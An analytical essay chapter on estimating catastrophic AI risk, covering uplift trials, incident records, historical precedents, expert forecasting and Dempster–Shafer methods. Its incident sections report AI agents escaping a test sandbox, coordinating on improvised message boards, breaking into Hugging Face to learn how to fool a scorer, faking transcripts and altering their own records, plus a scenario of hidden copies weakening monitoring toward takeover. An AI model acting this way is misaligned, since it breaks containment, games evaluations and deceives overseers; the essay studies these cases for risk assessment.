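Rare successes are even harder to measure. Suppose AI enabled one novice in a hundred to complete a dangerous project. If 1,000 novices tried, about ten would succeed, which could be disastrous. Yet a trial with 77 novices using AI would have about a 46% chance of producing no successes (0.99⁷⁷ ≈ 0.46). To have a 90% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 2%, researchers would need about 2,500 people in each group.

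A trial can measure progress as well as completion, as Hong and colleagues did with their 22 steps. Many people may reach an intermediate step even if almost nobody finishes, so a smaller trial can detect a difference. But that difference is useful for judging a harm only if the step is a bottleneck, because helping more people start a project doesn't necessarily help more people finish it.

For ethical reasons, researchers use proxy tasks, harmless work that requires some of the same skills, and have to argue that success would carry over to the harmful task. The laboratory trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a workplace, which probably made success easier than it would be for a real attacker. The paid students may have been less determined than someone with a cause, which would make success less likely, but researchers can't assume that the two errors cancel out.

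Models change faster than researchers can complete these trials. According to METR, four major models were released while the laboratory trial was under way, and Hong and colleagues published their results six months after it ended. The organiser proposes running large trials about every six months and using them to check the quick tests that developers run on each new model. The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, less than the estimated $2.9 million for one leading set of biology questions, so the main shortage is people who can run the trials well, rather than money.

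That schedule works only if developers can tighten a model's safeguards when a later trial finds a large uplift. They can do this with a model that runs on their own computers, but not with an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

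## Incidents and historical precedents

Real incidents can show whether AI systems cause harm outside the laboratory, because they involve determined attackers and unsuspecting victims, a combination that trials exclude for ethical reasons. A reliable account that something happened shows that it was feasible under the conditions of the time, without any need to estimate the probability of each step.

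A single incident gives only a rough estimate of how often such incidents happen. If analysts record one in a year of monitoring, and such incidents occur at random and at a steady rate, the 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from about one every 40 years to more than five a year. The incident also doesn't show that a much larger version could happen, or that AI was necessary, since the attackers might have succeeded with older tools.

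There are detailed first-hand accounts of two intrusions into computer networks by AI systems. In the campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, people directed the AI system. In July 2026, AI agents broke into the company Hugging Face without anyone directing them.

### The espionage campaign of September 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September of that year. Hackers were using its programming tool, Claude Code, against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded. It attributed the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group that it calls GTG-1002.

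Anthropic could see what the hackers asked Claude to do and how Claude responded. At peak, Claude carried out several operations a second, far faster than a person could. Anthropic inferred from the pace and volume of this activity that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the most important steps. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results.

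That percentage describes how the hackers divided the work, not whether they needed the AI. A state-sponsored group presumably has skilled people already, and this one relied overwhelmingly on standard, freely available tools. Claude may have let it attack more organisations at once or use fewer staff, but Anthropic had no similar campaign without AI to compare it with. If "a handful" means three to six, the hackers got into 10 to 20% of their targets, but nobody outside the group knows its success rate without AI.

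Claude also made the hackers' work harder because its output often exaggerated its findings and sometimes included invented ones, such as login details that did not work. Anthropic considers these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Outsiders could check very little of this account. In *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* (2025), the computer scientist Toby Murray pointed out that the account lacked indicators of compromise, the technical traces that other organisations can look for in their own records. According to BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025), Anthropic didn't answer requests for technical information, and some security researchers thought it had overstated the incident or made it up. The published report gives no evidence for the link to the Chinese state.

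Anthropic has a commercial interest in showing that its models are powerful and that its monitoring works. But it reported that Claude made things up, which makes the model look less capable. Its account is fairly good evidence that hackers used an AI agent for much of a real campaign, and weaker evidence of exactly how much the agent did or who the hackers were.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

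Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. On 16 July 2026, its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken into part of the company's network. Hugging Face did not yet know which model the agents used. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that the agents were its own.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents were taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. OpenAI had reduced their safeguards to measure their full abilities, and had tried to isolate them from the internet. The agents found ways to communicate with each other and get online, then broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. They obtained credentials, limited internal data and four private code repositories, but Hugging Face found no evidence that they had tampered with its public models and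 datasets.

Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' behaviour. They published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The main findings differ in the kind of evidence behind them and in who could check it.

| Finding | Evidence | Who checked it |
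|---|---|---|
| AI agents broke into Hugging Face | A log of more than 17,000 events | Hugging Face, with outside specialists |
| The agents belonged to OpenAI | Matching traces in both companies' investigations | Both companies, with the security firm CrowdStrike advising OpenAI |
| About 1,200 agents communicated and about 700 joined the attack | More than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts | METR and Redwood, using data that OpenAI supplied |
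| The agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's automated scorer worked | The agents' written reasoning | METR and Redwood, relying heavily on AI to read it |
| Training may have encouraged the behaviour | Records of earlier training runs | OpenAI |

The link to OpenAI is the best supported of the inferences. According to OpenAI's technical report, its staff found stolen credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its response. In its investigation, Hugging Face also found OpenAI's server name and an outside account that the agents had used for storage. Hugging Face had collected its evidence before it knew whose agents they were. Nobody has published comparable corroboration for the espionage campaign.

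The agents' motive is less certain. In late July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been looking for answers to the test. METR found that they already had a way to work out the answers, but wrongly believed that the scorer would reject answers obtained by cheating. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mostly to find out how to fool the scorer. OpenAI's August account also describes this mistaken belief, but still calls the search for solutions a primary driver.

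METR acknowledges several limits of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*. The researchers had too much text to read themselves, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. The agents had also faked small parts of about 7% of the transcripts. OpenAI chose which dates the investigation covered and could remove non-public information, although METR says the report notes any important removals. METR also admits that some of its drafting decisions reflected a wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. One commenter on the forum version of the report wanted investigators to have the kind of access that American air-crash investigators have.

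### What the intrusion shows about control

The incident shows that AI agents can escape a company's test environment and break into another company's live network without anyone telling them to. Most earlier simulated attacks had no active defenders, but Hugging Face had a security team, which detected the intrusion after the agents got in.

The conditions were unusual. METR thinks OpenAI's normal cyber safeguards would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, though it didn't investigate this. The test's 898 tasks also included 198 (22%) that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and OpenAI found that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board. The case is therefore much stronger evidence about persistent agents, running in large numbers with weak safeguards, that face tasks they can't complete honestly than about an agent helping an ordinary customer.

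OpenAI regained control. The agents got online on 8 July, and on 20 July the company traced the attack to them and began shutting down the test. The loss of control lasted about 12 days, and the agents were not trying to survive or to hide from people.

Ajeya Cotra, whose estimates Karnofsky adapted, was one of the investigators. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), she expects that within six months AI agents will probably be able to keep a hidden group of copies running inside an AI company. The agents could then recruit newer models and weaken the company's monitoring, which she thinks could plausibly lead to a takeover. The incident supports the early part of her argument, since the agents involved cooperated on long projects and experimented with altering records of their own actions. It offers no direct evidence that AI agents could stay hidden while people searched for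 them, or gain control of a government.

SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that the attack was new in its speed and autonomy, not in its techniques. A skilled human team could perhaps have carried out a similar intrusion, but none was trying to, and this attack would not have happened without the AI agents. For assessing loss of control over AI, the agents' role in causing the attack matters more than whether the techniques were new.

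### Warnings that named the class but not the sequence

People had warned about cyberattacks by autonomous AI agents before one hit Hugging Face in July 2026. California's SB 53, enacted on 29 September 2025, covers models that commit cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight or evade their developer's control. On 13 November, Anthropic wrote that the "barriers to performing sophisticated cyberattacks have dropped substantially" and predicted that they would keep falling. Four days later, Murray warned that organisations that neglected security could face a future in which "their secrets are stolen or operations disrupted by autonomous AI ...". After the attack on Hugging Face, the company said it matched a scenario that "the industry has been forecasting".

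None of these warnings described hundreds of agents, stuck on impossible tasks, setting up a message board and attacking a dataset host to learn about a scoring program. Even after the attack, Cotra began her investigation assuming that a few agents had escaped separately and were looking for answers. She also hadn't expected them to exchange so many messages, take risks to help each other or tamper with their own records. If analysts had required a description of this sequence before considering the danger, they would have ignored it until it happened.

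That argument is easy to overstate in hindsight. Baruch Fischhoff, who later ran the fault-tree experiment with car failures, showed in 1975 that people who know how an event turned out tend to think it was more predictable than it was. Broad warnings make this bias worse because so many events can fulfil them. Murray's warning would have come true if agents had attacked a bank, a hospital or a newspaper, for any reason and in any year.

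A fair test would also count the warnings that failed. After the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo attacked the Tokyo underground with nerve gas in 1995, several prominent Americans predicted that terrorists would cause mass casualties with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons within five or ten years. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) revisits those predictions roughly 25 years later, by which time no terrorist attack with such weapons had killed thousands of people. The predictions also concerned a class of harm, and they gave more precise dates than most people who write about AI do.

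Hindsight also affects how people judge missed signals. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several warnings. In its technical report, OpenAI accepts that, "[w]ith the benefit of hindsight", some early signals could have prompted a faster response. To judge this fairly, an outsider would need to know how many similar alerts had been false alarms. But one signal was fairly clear at the time. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff had already traced suspicious activity to ExploitGym agents that were using an improvised message board, and advised that there was no need to stop the test.

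### Three physicists and a weapon design

Precedents from before modern AI can show which requirements limited people in the past. The Nth Country Experiment tested whether secrecy about weapon design was one such limit. Gizmodo's *The U.S. Government Just Declassified Cold War-Era Docs About DIY Nukes* reports that the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California hired three young physicists just out of university and asked them to design a nuclear weapon from public sources. The work began in spring 1964. The National Security Archive, which has published the surviving documents, says the team produced a "credible" design within three years. The experiment's conclusion was that a government with limited resources could develop such a weapon.

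People who think nuclear terrorism is feasible can point to the Nth Country Experiment as evidence that three inexperienced physicists could acquire the necessary design knowledge six decades ago. Those who doubt it can reply that the team produced only a design. The physicists didn't have to obtain fissile material, and the laboratory's conclusion was about a government, not a terrorist group. The released version of *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* (Frank, 1967) is redacted, so most readers have to trust the laboratory's judgement that the design was credible.

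Both sides can be right, because a weapon requires both a design and material. The experiment suggests that design knowledge was not the main obstacle, so an AI model that supplies it is less alarming than it first appears. AI might still save time, since the original work took three trained physicists up to nine person-years in total. A group without physicists might not have managed it at all.

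### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo had money, trained staff and the desire to kill on a huge scale. Its attack in Tokyo killed 13 people and injured more than 5,500, according to Zanders's *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*. The attack could meet California's threshold for a catastrophe if enough of the injuries were serious, but it probably falls short of OpenAI's.

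Aum Shinrikyo's biological programme failed. Bleek, in *CNS Issue Brief*, calls it the most extensive non-state programme of its kind yet discovered, and finds that repeated failures did not deter the cult. Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2012) give the most detailed account in *Aum Shinrikyo*. Their research drew on interviews with leading members, some of them on death row, according to NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*.

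Sceptics cite Aum as evidence that even a rich and committed group can't cause mass casualties this way. Others argue that Aum carried out a nerve-gas attack without any AI, kept trying after its failures, and might have done far worse with better advice. Each side makes an assumption about why the group's biological work failed. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary who led research on the group, emphasises practical skill. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) quotes him as saying that growing bacteria requires a "hands-on feel", whereas trained people can make chemical weapons by following a recipe.

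If Danzig is right, the question for AI is whether a model can teach practical skill or make up for the lack of it. Aum had no such help, so its history can't show whether this is possible. The laboratory trial with 153 novices is more direct evidence, but it was too small to settle the question. Aum is better evidence about motivation, because at least one group was willing to spend years on such a project. But it is one of very few known cases, and analysts hear only about the programmes that somebody discovers.

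### What incident records leave out

The same problem affects records of AI incidents. The public AI Incident Database groups press articles by incident. Its entry for the espionage campaign includes the BleepingComputer article, in which experts doubt Anthropic's account. An entry shows only that someone reported an event, which an investigator may not have confirmed. Incidents that no journalist hears about are likely to be missing.

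The public record can miss incidents because companies and victims often have reasons to keep quiet, and spies succeed by staying hidden. Even a company that reports everything it finds can see only its own systems, as Anthropic acknowledges about Claude. OpenAI describes the Hugging Face attack as the first known case of a group of AI agents acting offensively without permission. Several researchers told METR that the models involved had been making unauthorised message boards since at least May, and METR notes that other companies' agents have made them too. The behaviour that led to the attack was therefore more common than the public record suggested.

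Incident counts don't show how common incidents are without a denominator, such as the number of users, attempted attacks or agent runs. One catalogue of security research lists a single group label for Anthropic's report of November 2025 and 37 for its misuse report of September 2026. The later report covers many cases and the earlier one a single campaign, so these counts don't show that misuse rose 37-fold. Anthropic may also have gained users or become better at catching offenders. If a company detects 10% of misuse one year and 30% the next, the number of cases it reports will triple even if nothing else changes.

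It is also hard to tell whether AI contributed to an incident. A database may record that attackers used an AI system without showing that it made any difference. AI's role can also go unrecorded, because a victim may never learn that AI wrote a convincing message or found a weakness. Better investigations would help with both problems. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants independent researchers to examine the root causes of serious incidents and accepts that a full inquiry could take months.

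### When nothing has happened yet

For many of the worst harms there are no incidents to count. A statistical shortcut called the rule of three shows how much reassurance this can provide. Suppose an event has the same chance p of happening in each of n independent trials. The chance that it never happens is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest value of p that would still leave a 5% chance of seeing nothing satisfies

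(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

and, unless n is small, the solution is approximately

p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This value is the 95% upper bound on p. If 300 comparable trials pass without an accident, the bound is 1% per trial.

Treating each of the 25 years without a terrorist attack that killed thousands using chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons as a trial gives an upper bound of about 12% on the annual probability of such an attack, or 11% by the exact formula. At that rate, the chance of at least one attack in the following decade would be about 70%. This is the highest rate that the record fails to exclude, not the most likely one, but it shows that 25 years without such an attack are weaker evidence of low risk than they may seem.

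The record counts against the most confident predictions. If an attack had been 90% likely within ten years and the rate had stayed the same, the chance of 25 years without one would have been only 0.3%. If an attack had been 40% likely, that chance would have been 28%, so the record is only weak evidence against that estimate.

The trials also have to be independent. If a company runs 10,000 AI agents and none attacks anyone, the rule gives an upper bound of 0.03% per agent. But the agents in the Hugging Face incident shared their discoveries, and about 700 of them joined one attack. If the 10,000 agents worked in ten groups whose members could influence each other, it may be more accurate to count ten trials. The bound is then about 26% per group.

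The most serious problem for AI is the word "comparable". Tests of last year's model are trials of a different system, and a new model may be able to do something that no earlier one could. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that the expected number of incidents doubles every year, starting at r. Over ten years the expected total is

r + 2r + 4r + … + 512r = 1,023r

If the expected number of incidents is r in the first year and doubles every year, the expected total over ten years is 1,023r. If no incidents occur in those ten years, the 95% upper bound on this total is about 3. The expected number for the eleventh year is 1,024r, so its upper bound is also about 3. With a steady rate, the bound for that year would be only 0.3. Even after 20 years of doubling without an incident, the bound for the next year would still be about 3.

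Nobody has shown that AI incidents follow such a pattern, and better defences could lower the rate instead. An analyst therefore has to ask whether what prevented the harm in the past is still in place. A chatbot doesn't make fissile material much easier to produce, so the decades without a terrorist nuclear bomb are still some evidence about the next few years. The years before 2025 without a known large-scale cyberattack run mostly by AI were much weaker evidence, because for most of that time no AI system could have carried one out.

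## Expert judgement and ways to express ignorance

When analysts have no incidents to count and cannot safely run an experiment, they usually ask specialists how likely a harm is. Specialists can estimate this for a whole class of harm without describing how any event in it would unfold. But nobody else can check the reasoning behind an estimate given without explanation, and a specialist who has just read a vivid story may overestimate how likely such events are, which is one of the errors Tversky and Kahneman found.

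*An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2024; first published in 2020) reviews 67 estimates of the likelihood of existential hazards, which threaten human extinction or the collapse of civilisation. About 45% of the sources relied at least partly on opinion, including every source on AI.

### Estimating in rounds

The simplest method is to survey many experts and take the median. This cancels out errors if each expert is slightly more likely to be right than wrong and their mistakes are independent. But AI researchers often attend the same conferences and read the same papers, so they may share mistakes that a larger survey won't remove.

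The Delphi technique, which RAND developed in the 1950s, is a form of structured expert elicitation. The experts first make separate estimates, so that nobody just follows a senior colleague. A facilitator then sends everyone an anonymous summary of the estimates and the reasons for them, and asks anyone with an extreme estimate to justify it. The experts revise their figures, sometimes over several rounds, and the facilitator combines the results.

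Suppose four experts put the annual chance of a large AI-enabled blackout at 1%, and a fifth puts it at 20%. The median in a survey would be 1%. In a Delphi study, the fifth might explain that most power companies in the region use the same control software, which the others hadn't known, and the median might rise. Or the others might point out that staff can run the equipment by hand, and the fifth might lower their estimate.

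Delphi studies often push experts towards a consensus, which can hide real disagreement. The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) does not seek consensus. Experts argue with each other directly, then submit final estimates anonymously. Roger Cooke's method gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions with known answers. Beard and colleagues think this method is poorly suited to existential hazards, because nobody can test experts on catastrophes that have never happened, and success at short-term forecasts may not carry over to them.

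How the interviewer asks the question also matters. Beard and colleagues describe unpublished work by David Manheim, who asked infectious disease experts about a natural disease that kills a billion people. They disputed that this could happen. Manheim asked them for a fundamental reason why it couldn't, and then what properties such a disease would need. Most then gave useful estimates that agreed reasonably well. One still called the event impossible, but now argued that public health agencies would always stop it.

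Manheim asked what any such disease would require, without specifying a sequence of events. His question turned the flat denial that such a disease was possible into a claim about public health agencies, and other people could examine that claim.

### What the 2020 review recommended

Beard and colleagues rated each method on its rigour, its handling of uncertainty, its accessibility to small research groups and its usefulness for policy. These are some of their ratings:

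| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person's opinion | Low to medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Survey of opinions | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Delphi and similar methods | Medium to high | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Prediction markets | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Bayesian networks | Medium to high | High | Low | Medium |

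They concluded that no method is best for every purpose, but that researchers should use Delphi and similar techniques much more, especially for AI, where unstructured surveys were common. They also complained that people kept repeating badly made estimates when better ones existed. The ratings are informal, so they are also a form of expert opinion.

### Sceptical and concerned forecasters

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity. The 169 participants included experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. They worked through four stages of discussion, with rewards for reasons that helped others forecast better. The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 (cited in Lohn 2026, *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*). AI experts thought extinction much more likely, and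 neither side persuaded the other.

The institute then tried to find out why. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were concerned about AI (*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*). The groups spent eight weeks in 2023 reading, forecasting and arguing. The question was slightly broader than extinction, since it also covered a collapse from which humanity would not recover.

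| Median forecast | Sceptical group | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI outperforms humans at over 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

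Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably doesn't explain their disagreement. The concerned group found it persuasive that, historically, less intelligent species have often died out when a more intelligent one arrived, as large mammals did on most continents after humans arrived. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. Some also thought that an AI would need strong physical abilities to do great harm, and that people would still have to do many of the remaining tasks.

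The sceptics tended to distrust theoretical arguments with many steps, while the concerned group gave them more weight. The dispute over Carlsmith's six premises showed that both attitudes have some merit.

The sceptics said that demonstrations of dangerous abilities or of AI systems seeking power would change their views. One of the best questions the groups found was whether METR or a similar organisation would report, before 2030, that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. But Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents, which was 22.7 percentage points, by only about 1.2 points. The attack on Hugging Face is closer to the evidence the sceptics wanted than anything available in 2023, but the agents involved weren't trying to survive.

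The organisers chose people because they disagreed, and found the concerned group through the project's funder and the effective altruism movement, so 0.1% and 25% don't represent the range of expert opinion. The table suggests that much of the disagreement is about timing. Both groups expected very capable AI this century and saw a substantial chance of severe harm eventually, though that broader category included a halving of the population or a great loss of well-being. They still disagreed about whether killing everyone would remain difficult for an advanced AI, which is an important question about feasibility.

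### Conditional forecasts of biological risk

Experts can also estimate how likely a harm would be if a measurable event happened first. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a study in which 46 experts in biology or biosecurity and 22 skilled forecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that kills more than 100,000 people.

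| Condition | Median expert's estimate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with protected AI models and screening of orders for genetic material | 0.4% |

The last row is useful to a government because it suggests that safeguards could remove most of the added risk, even if the capability arrives. Oddly, the experts raised their estimate more for a test score than for half of non-experts being able to make a virus. They may have taken the score as a sign of wider abilities, or they may not have compared their two answers.

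Conditional estimates have to fit together. If E is the epidemic and C the capability,

P(E) = P(E|C) × P(C) + P(E|not C) × P(not C)

With P(E) at 0.3% and P(E|C) at 1.5%, P(C) is at most 20%, and reaches 20% only if the epidemic could not happen without the capability. Group medians don't have to obey this formula, but the experts did think the capability was distant. Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025.

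It doesn't follow that the risk is now 1.5%, because when a model passes a test years early, experts may reasonably decide that the test was a poorer guide to danger than they had thought. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) reports a later survey of 77 superforecasters, virologists and biosecurity experts, conducted after o3 had matched the virologists. The median estimate for a similar outbreak in 2028 was still 0.3%, which suggests such a reassessment. These were separate surveys, so the comparison is rough.

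The estimates also varied widely. A quarter of the respondents gave 0.005% or less, and another quarter gave 1% or more. After learning that AI had not measurably helped the 153 laboratory novices, 26 of the 65 who replied again lowered their estimates, 30 kept them the same and nine raised them. The median fell to 0.2%. They said they would put the risk at 0.7% if a future trial found a 25% success rate with AI and 5% without it.

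### How the forecasts have held up

Some of the 2022 tournament's questions now have answers, and participants badly underestimated AI progress, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*. On four measures of progress, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and domain experts 24.6%. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

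Forecasters made the opposite mistake about the laboratory trial. Parry and colleagues report a median prediction that 27% of novices with AI would complete the core tasks, but 5.2% did. Virologists, who knew most about the work, were furthest off, predicting 40%. These cases are consistent with the idea that people underestimate how fast AI improves on tests but overestimate how much it helps others in practice, though two cases are far too few to establish that pattern. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the combined predictions for 2025 were about right on test scores but too low on AI companies' revenue.

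The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that experts and superforecasters had raised their expectations of AI's impact by spring 2026. This change doesn't establish whose estimates of catastrophe to trust. In the 2022 tournament, the institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on short-term questions and beliefs about long-term risks. Median forecasts were much more accurate than typical individual ones, so there is good reason to combine estimates. But the individuals did no better than simply predicting no change, partly because many questions concerned rare events or slow trends.

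Evidence on longer-range forecasts is scarce. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored predictions made in 1988 and 1997 about events up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to borders. The samples were small, and the researchers deliberately chose subjects that change slowly, whereas AI is much harder to forecast.

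Tetlock and colleagues also note that people often misjudge how a steady annual risk builds up. Some forecasters add the annual risks together, which gives too high a total, while others average them and end up far too low. A forecaster who thinks carefully about next year's risk could therefore still give a poor estimate of the risk by 2100.

### Randomness and ignorance in a single number

Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. A single estimate such as "25%" does not show how much of an expert's uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge.

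Andrew Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), illustrates the problem with a six-sided die. You have seen three of its sides, one with a star and two blank, and want to know the chances of rolling a star.

You have seen one star and two blanks on a six-sided die, so between 1/6 and 4/6 of its sides have stars. The same evidence gives a 1/3 probability of rolling a star if you assume that the hidden sides resemble the ones you have seen, and 5/12, or about 42%, if you assume that each hidden side has an even chance of having a star.

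Now imagine another die on which you can see all six sides, two of which have stars. The probability of a star is again 1/3, but here the uncertainty is entirely random. Turning the dice over might change your estimate for the first but not for the second. Someone told only the probability couldn't tell which die it described.

Specialists call randomness aleatoric uncertainty and lack of knowledge epistemic uncertainty. Lohn thinks AI catastrophe is mostly a matter of the second kind, while ordinary cyber intrusions are common enough for statistics to be useful. He proposes that experts give three numbers that add up to one:

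[C, N, I]

C is their certainty that the catastrophe will happen, N their certainty that it won't, and I their ignorance. Then

Belief = C

Plausibility = 1 − N = C + I

In evidence theory, also called Dempster–Shafer theory, Belief measures the evidence for an outcome, and Plausibility is 1 minus the evidence against it. For the first die, the triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6], so Belief is 1/6 and Plausibility is 4/6. For the second, the triplet is [1/3, 2/3, 0], so Belief and Plausibility both equal the probability, 1/3.

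Lohn converts a triplet into a probability by ignoring I and calculating C / (C + N). An expert who says 25% might therefore mean [0.25, 0.75, 0], if they think they know everything relevant except how chance will turn out, or [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], if they know almost nothing. Plausibility is 0.25 in the first case and 0.997 in the second.

Lohn applies this to the sceptical and concerned groups, whose starting estimates differed by a factor of 250. The sceptics could hold [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the concerned group [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. Both would see equally little evidence for a catastrophe and disagree only about the evidence against it and how much they didn't know. This is only a mathematical possibility, because nobody asked the groups for triplets, and Lohn accepts that their stated reasons point to different levels of Belief.

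### Combining two experts

Suppose expert A gives [0.15, 0.85, 0] and expert B gives [0.20, 0.80, 0]. Neither admits any ignorance. To combine them, Lohn multiplies each part of A's assessment by each part of B's:

- Both support catastrophe: 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03
- Both support no catastrophe: 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68
- They conflict: 0.15 × 0.80 + 0.85 × 0.20 = 0.12 + 0.17 = 0.29

The remaining question is what to do with the 0.29. Dempster's rule discards it and rescales the rest so that it adds up to one:

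0.03 / (1 − 0.29) ≈ 0.042

Because no ignorance is left, Belief and Plausibility are both 0.042. Yager's rule instead counts the conflict as ignorance, which gives [0.03, 0.68, 0.29], so Belief is 0.03 and Plausibility is 1 − 0.68 = 0.32.

Both rules assume that the experts have independent evidence. If A and B have read the same articles, Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling, which multiplies the square roots of their estimates and rescales the results. For this pair it gives about 0.17, which is between the two estimates. Since many AI experts rely on the same arguments, pooling will often be the safer choice.

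The assessor also has to decide what the experts meant. If A's 0.85 and B's 0.80 expressed ignorance rather than evidence against catastrophe, the triplets would be [0.15, 0, 0.85] and [0.20, 0, 0.80], and the combined Belief would be 0.32 and the Plausibility 1.

### Objections to Belief and Plausibility

The most obvious objection is that different combination rules give different results. An assessor can report 4%, 17%, or a range from 3% to 32% from the same two experts' answers. Lohn calls this an important shortcoming and says that no rule is always best. An assessor who tried several rules and published the most convenient answer would be hard to catch, so assessors should choose the rule before the experts reply.

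Dempster's rule combines two expert estimates of 15% and 20% into 4.2%, which may also seem strange. Ordinary probability theory gives the same result for independent experts who started from even odds, because both estimates are then evidence against catastrophe. If the experts had instead started from 1%, both estimates would be evidence for it, and combining them properly would give about 81%. The rule's answer is therefore only as good as its implicit assumption of even odds.

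Combining conflicting judgements can produce paradoxes. In an example by the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh, one doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis and another is 99% sure of concussion. Each gives the remaining 1% to a brain tumour. Dempster's rule gives the tumour a Belief of 1, because it is the only diagnosis both doctors consider possible. Yager's rule gives a much more sensible result, assigning the tumour a Belief of only 0.0001 and treating the rest as ignorance.

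People have also had less practice at judging Belief and Plausibility than at judging probability. Forecasters can use the Brier score to train their probability judgements, but it is unclear how to score a Belief of 0.03 and a Plausibility of 0.32 after the event. Lohn replies that it may sometimes be easier to judge how reliable an expert is than whether the expert's claim is true. He admits that all these figures are attempts to quantify the unknowable, and says he mainly aims to communicate more clearly rather than to be more accurate.

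Someone who knows nothing about a proposed harm would assign it the triplet [0, 0, 1], which gives it a Plausibility of 1 however fanciful it is. Lohn expects large Plausibility figures to encourage stronger policy on AI, but an official who acted on Plausibility alone would prioritize the least-studied harms. The conversion to probability also fails for this triplet, because 0 / (0 + 0) is undefined. For [0.001, 0, 0.999], it gives a probability of 100% from almost no evidence.

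A defender of ordinary probability could avoid some of this by giving a range of possible values with a probability for each. Lohn considers this better than a single figure, but objects that analysts must then choose the shape of the distribution, usually with little justification. Beard and colleagues recommend the simpler approach of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews climate research for governments. The panel states how likely a finding is and, separately, how confident its authors are in the evidence.

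### Acting on a high Plausibility and a low Belief

Suppose an assessor gives an AI-enabled regional blackout the triplet [0.02, 0.18, 0.80]. Belief is then 2% and Plausibility is 82%. The evidence doesn't establish that the blackout will happen, but is far from ruling it out.

An official can compare these figures with the cost of a precaution. Suppose the blackout would cost $10 billion and the precaution would prevent it completely. A $100 million precaution is worth buying if the risk is above 1%, and even the Belief is higher than that. A $9 billion precaution is worth buying only if the risk is above 90%, which is higher than the Plausibility. For a $1 billion precaution the threshold is 10%, which lies between the Belief and the Plausibility, so the evidence isn't enough to show whether it is worth buying.

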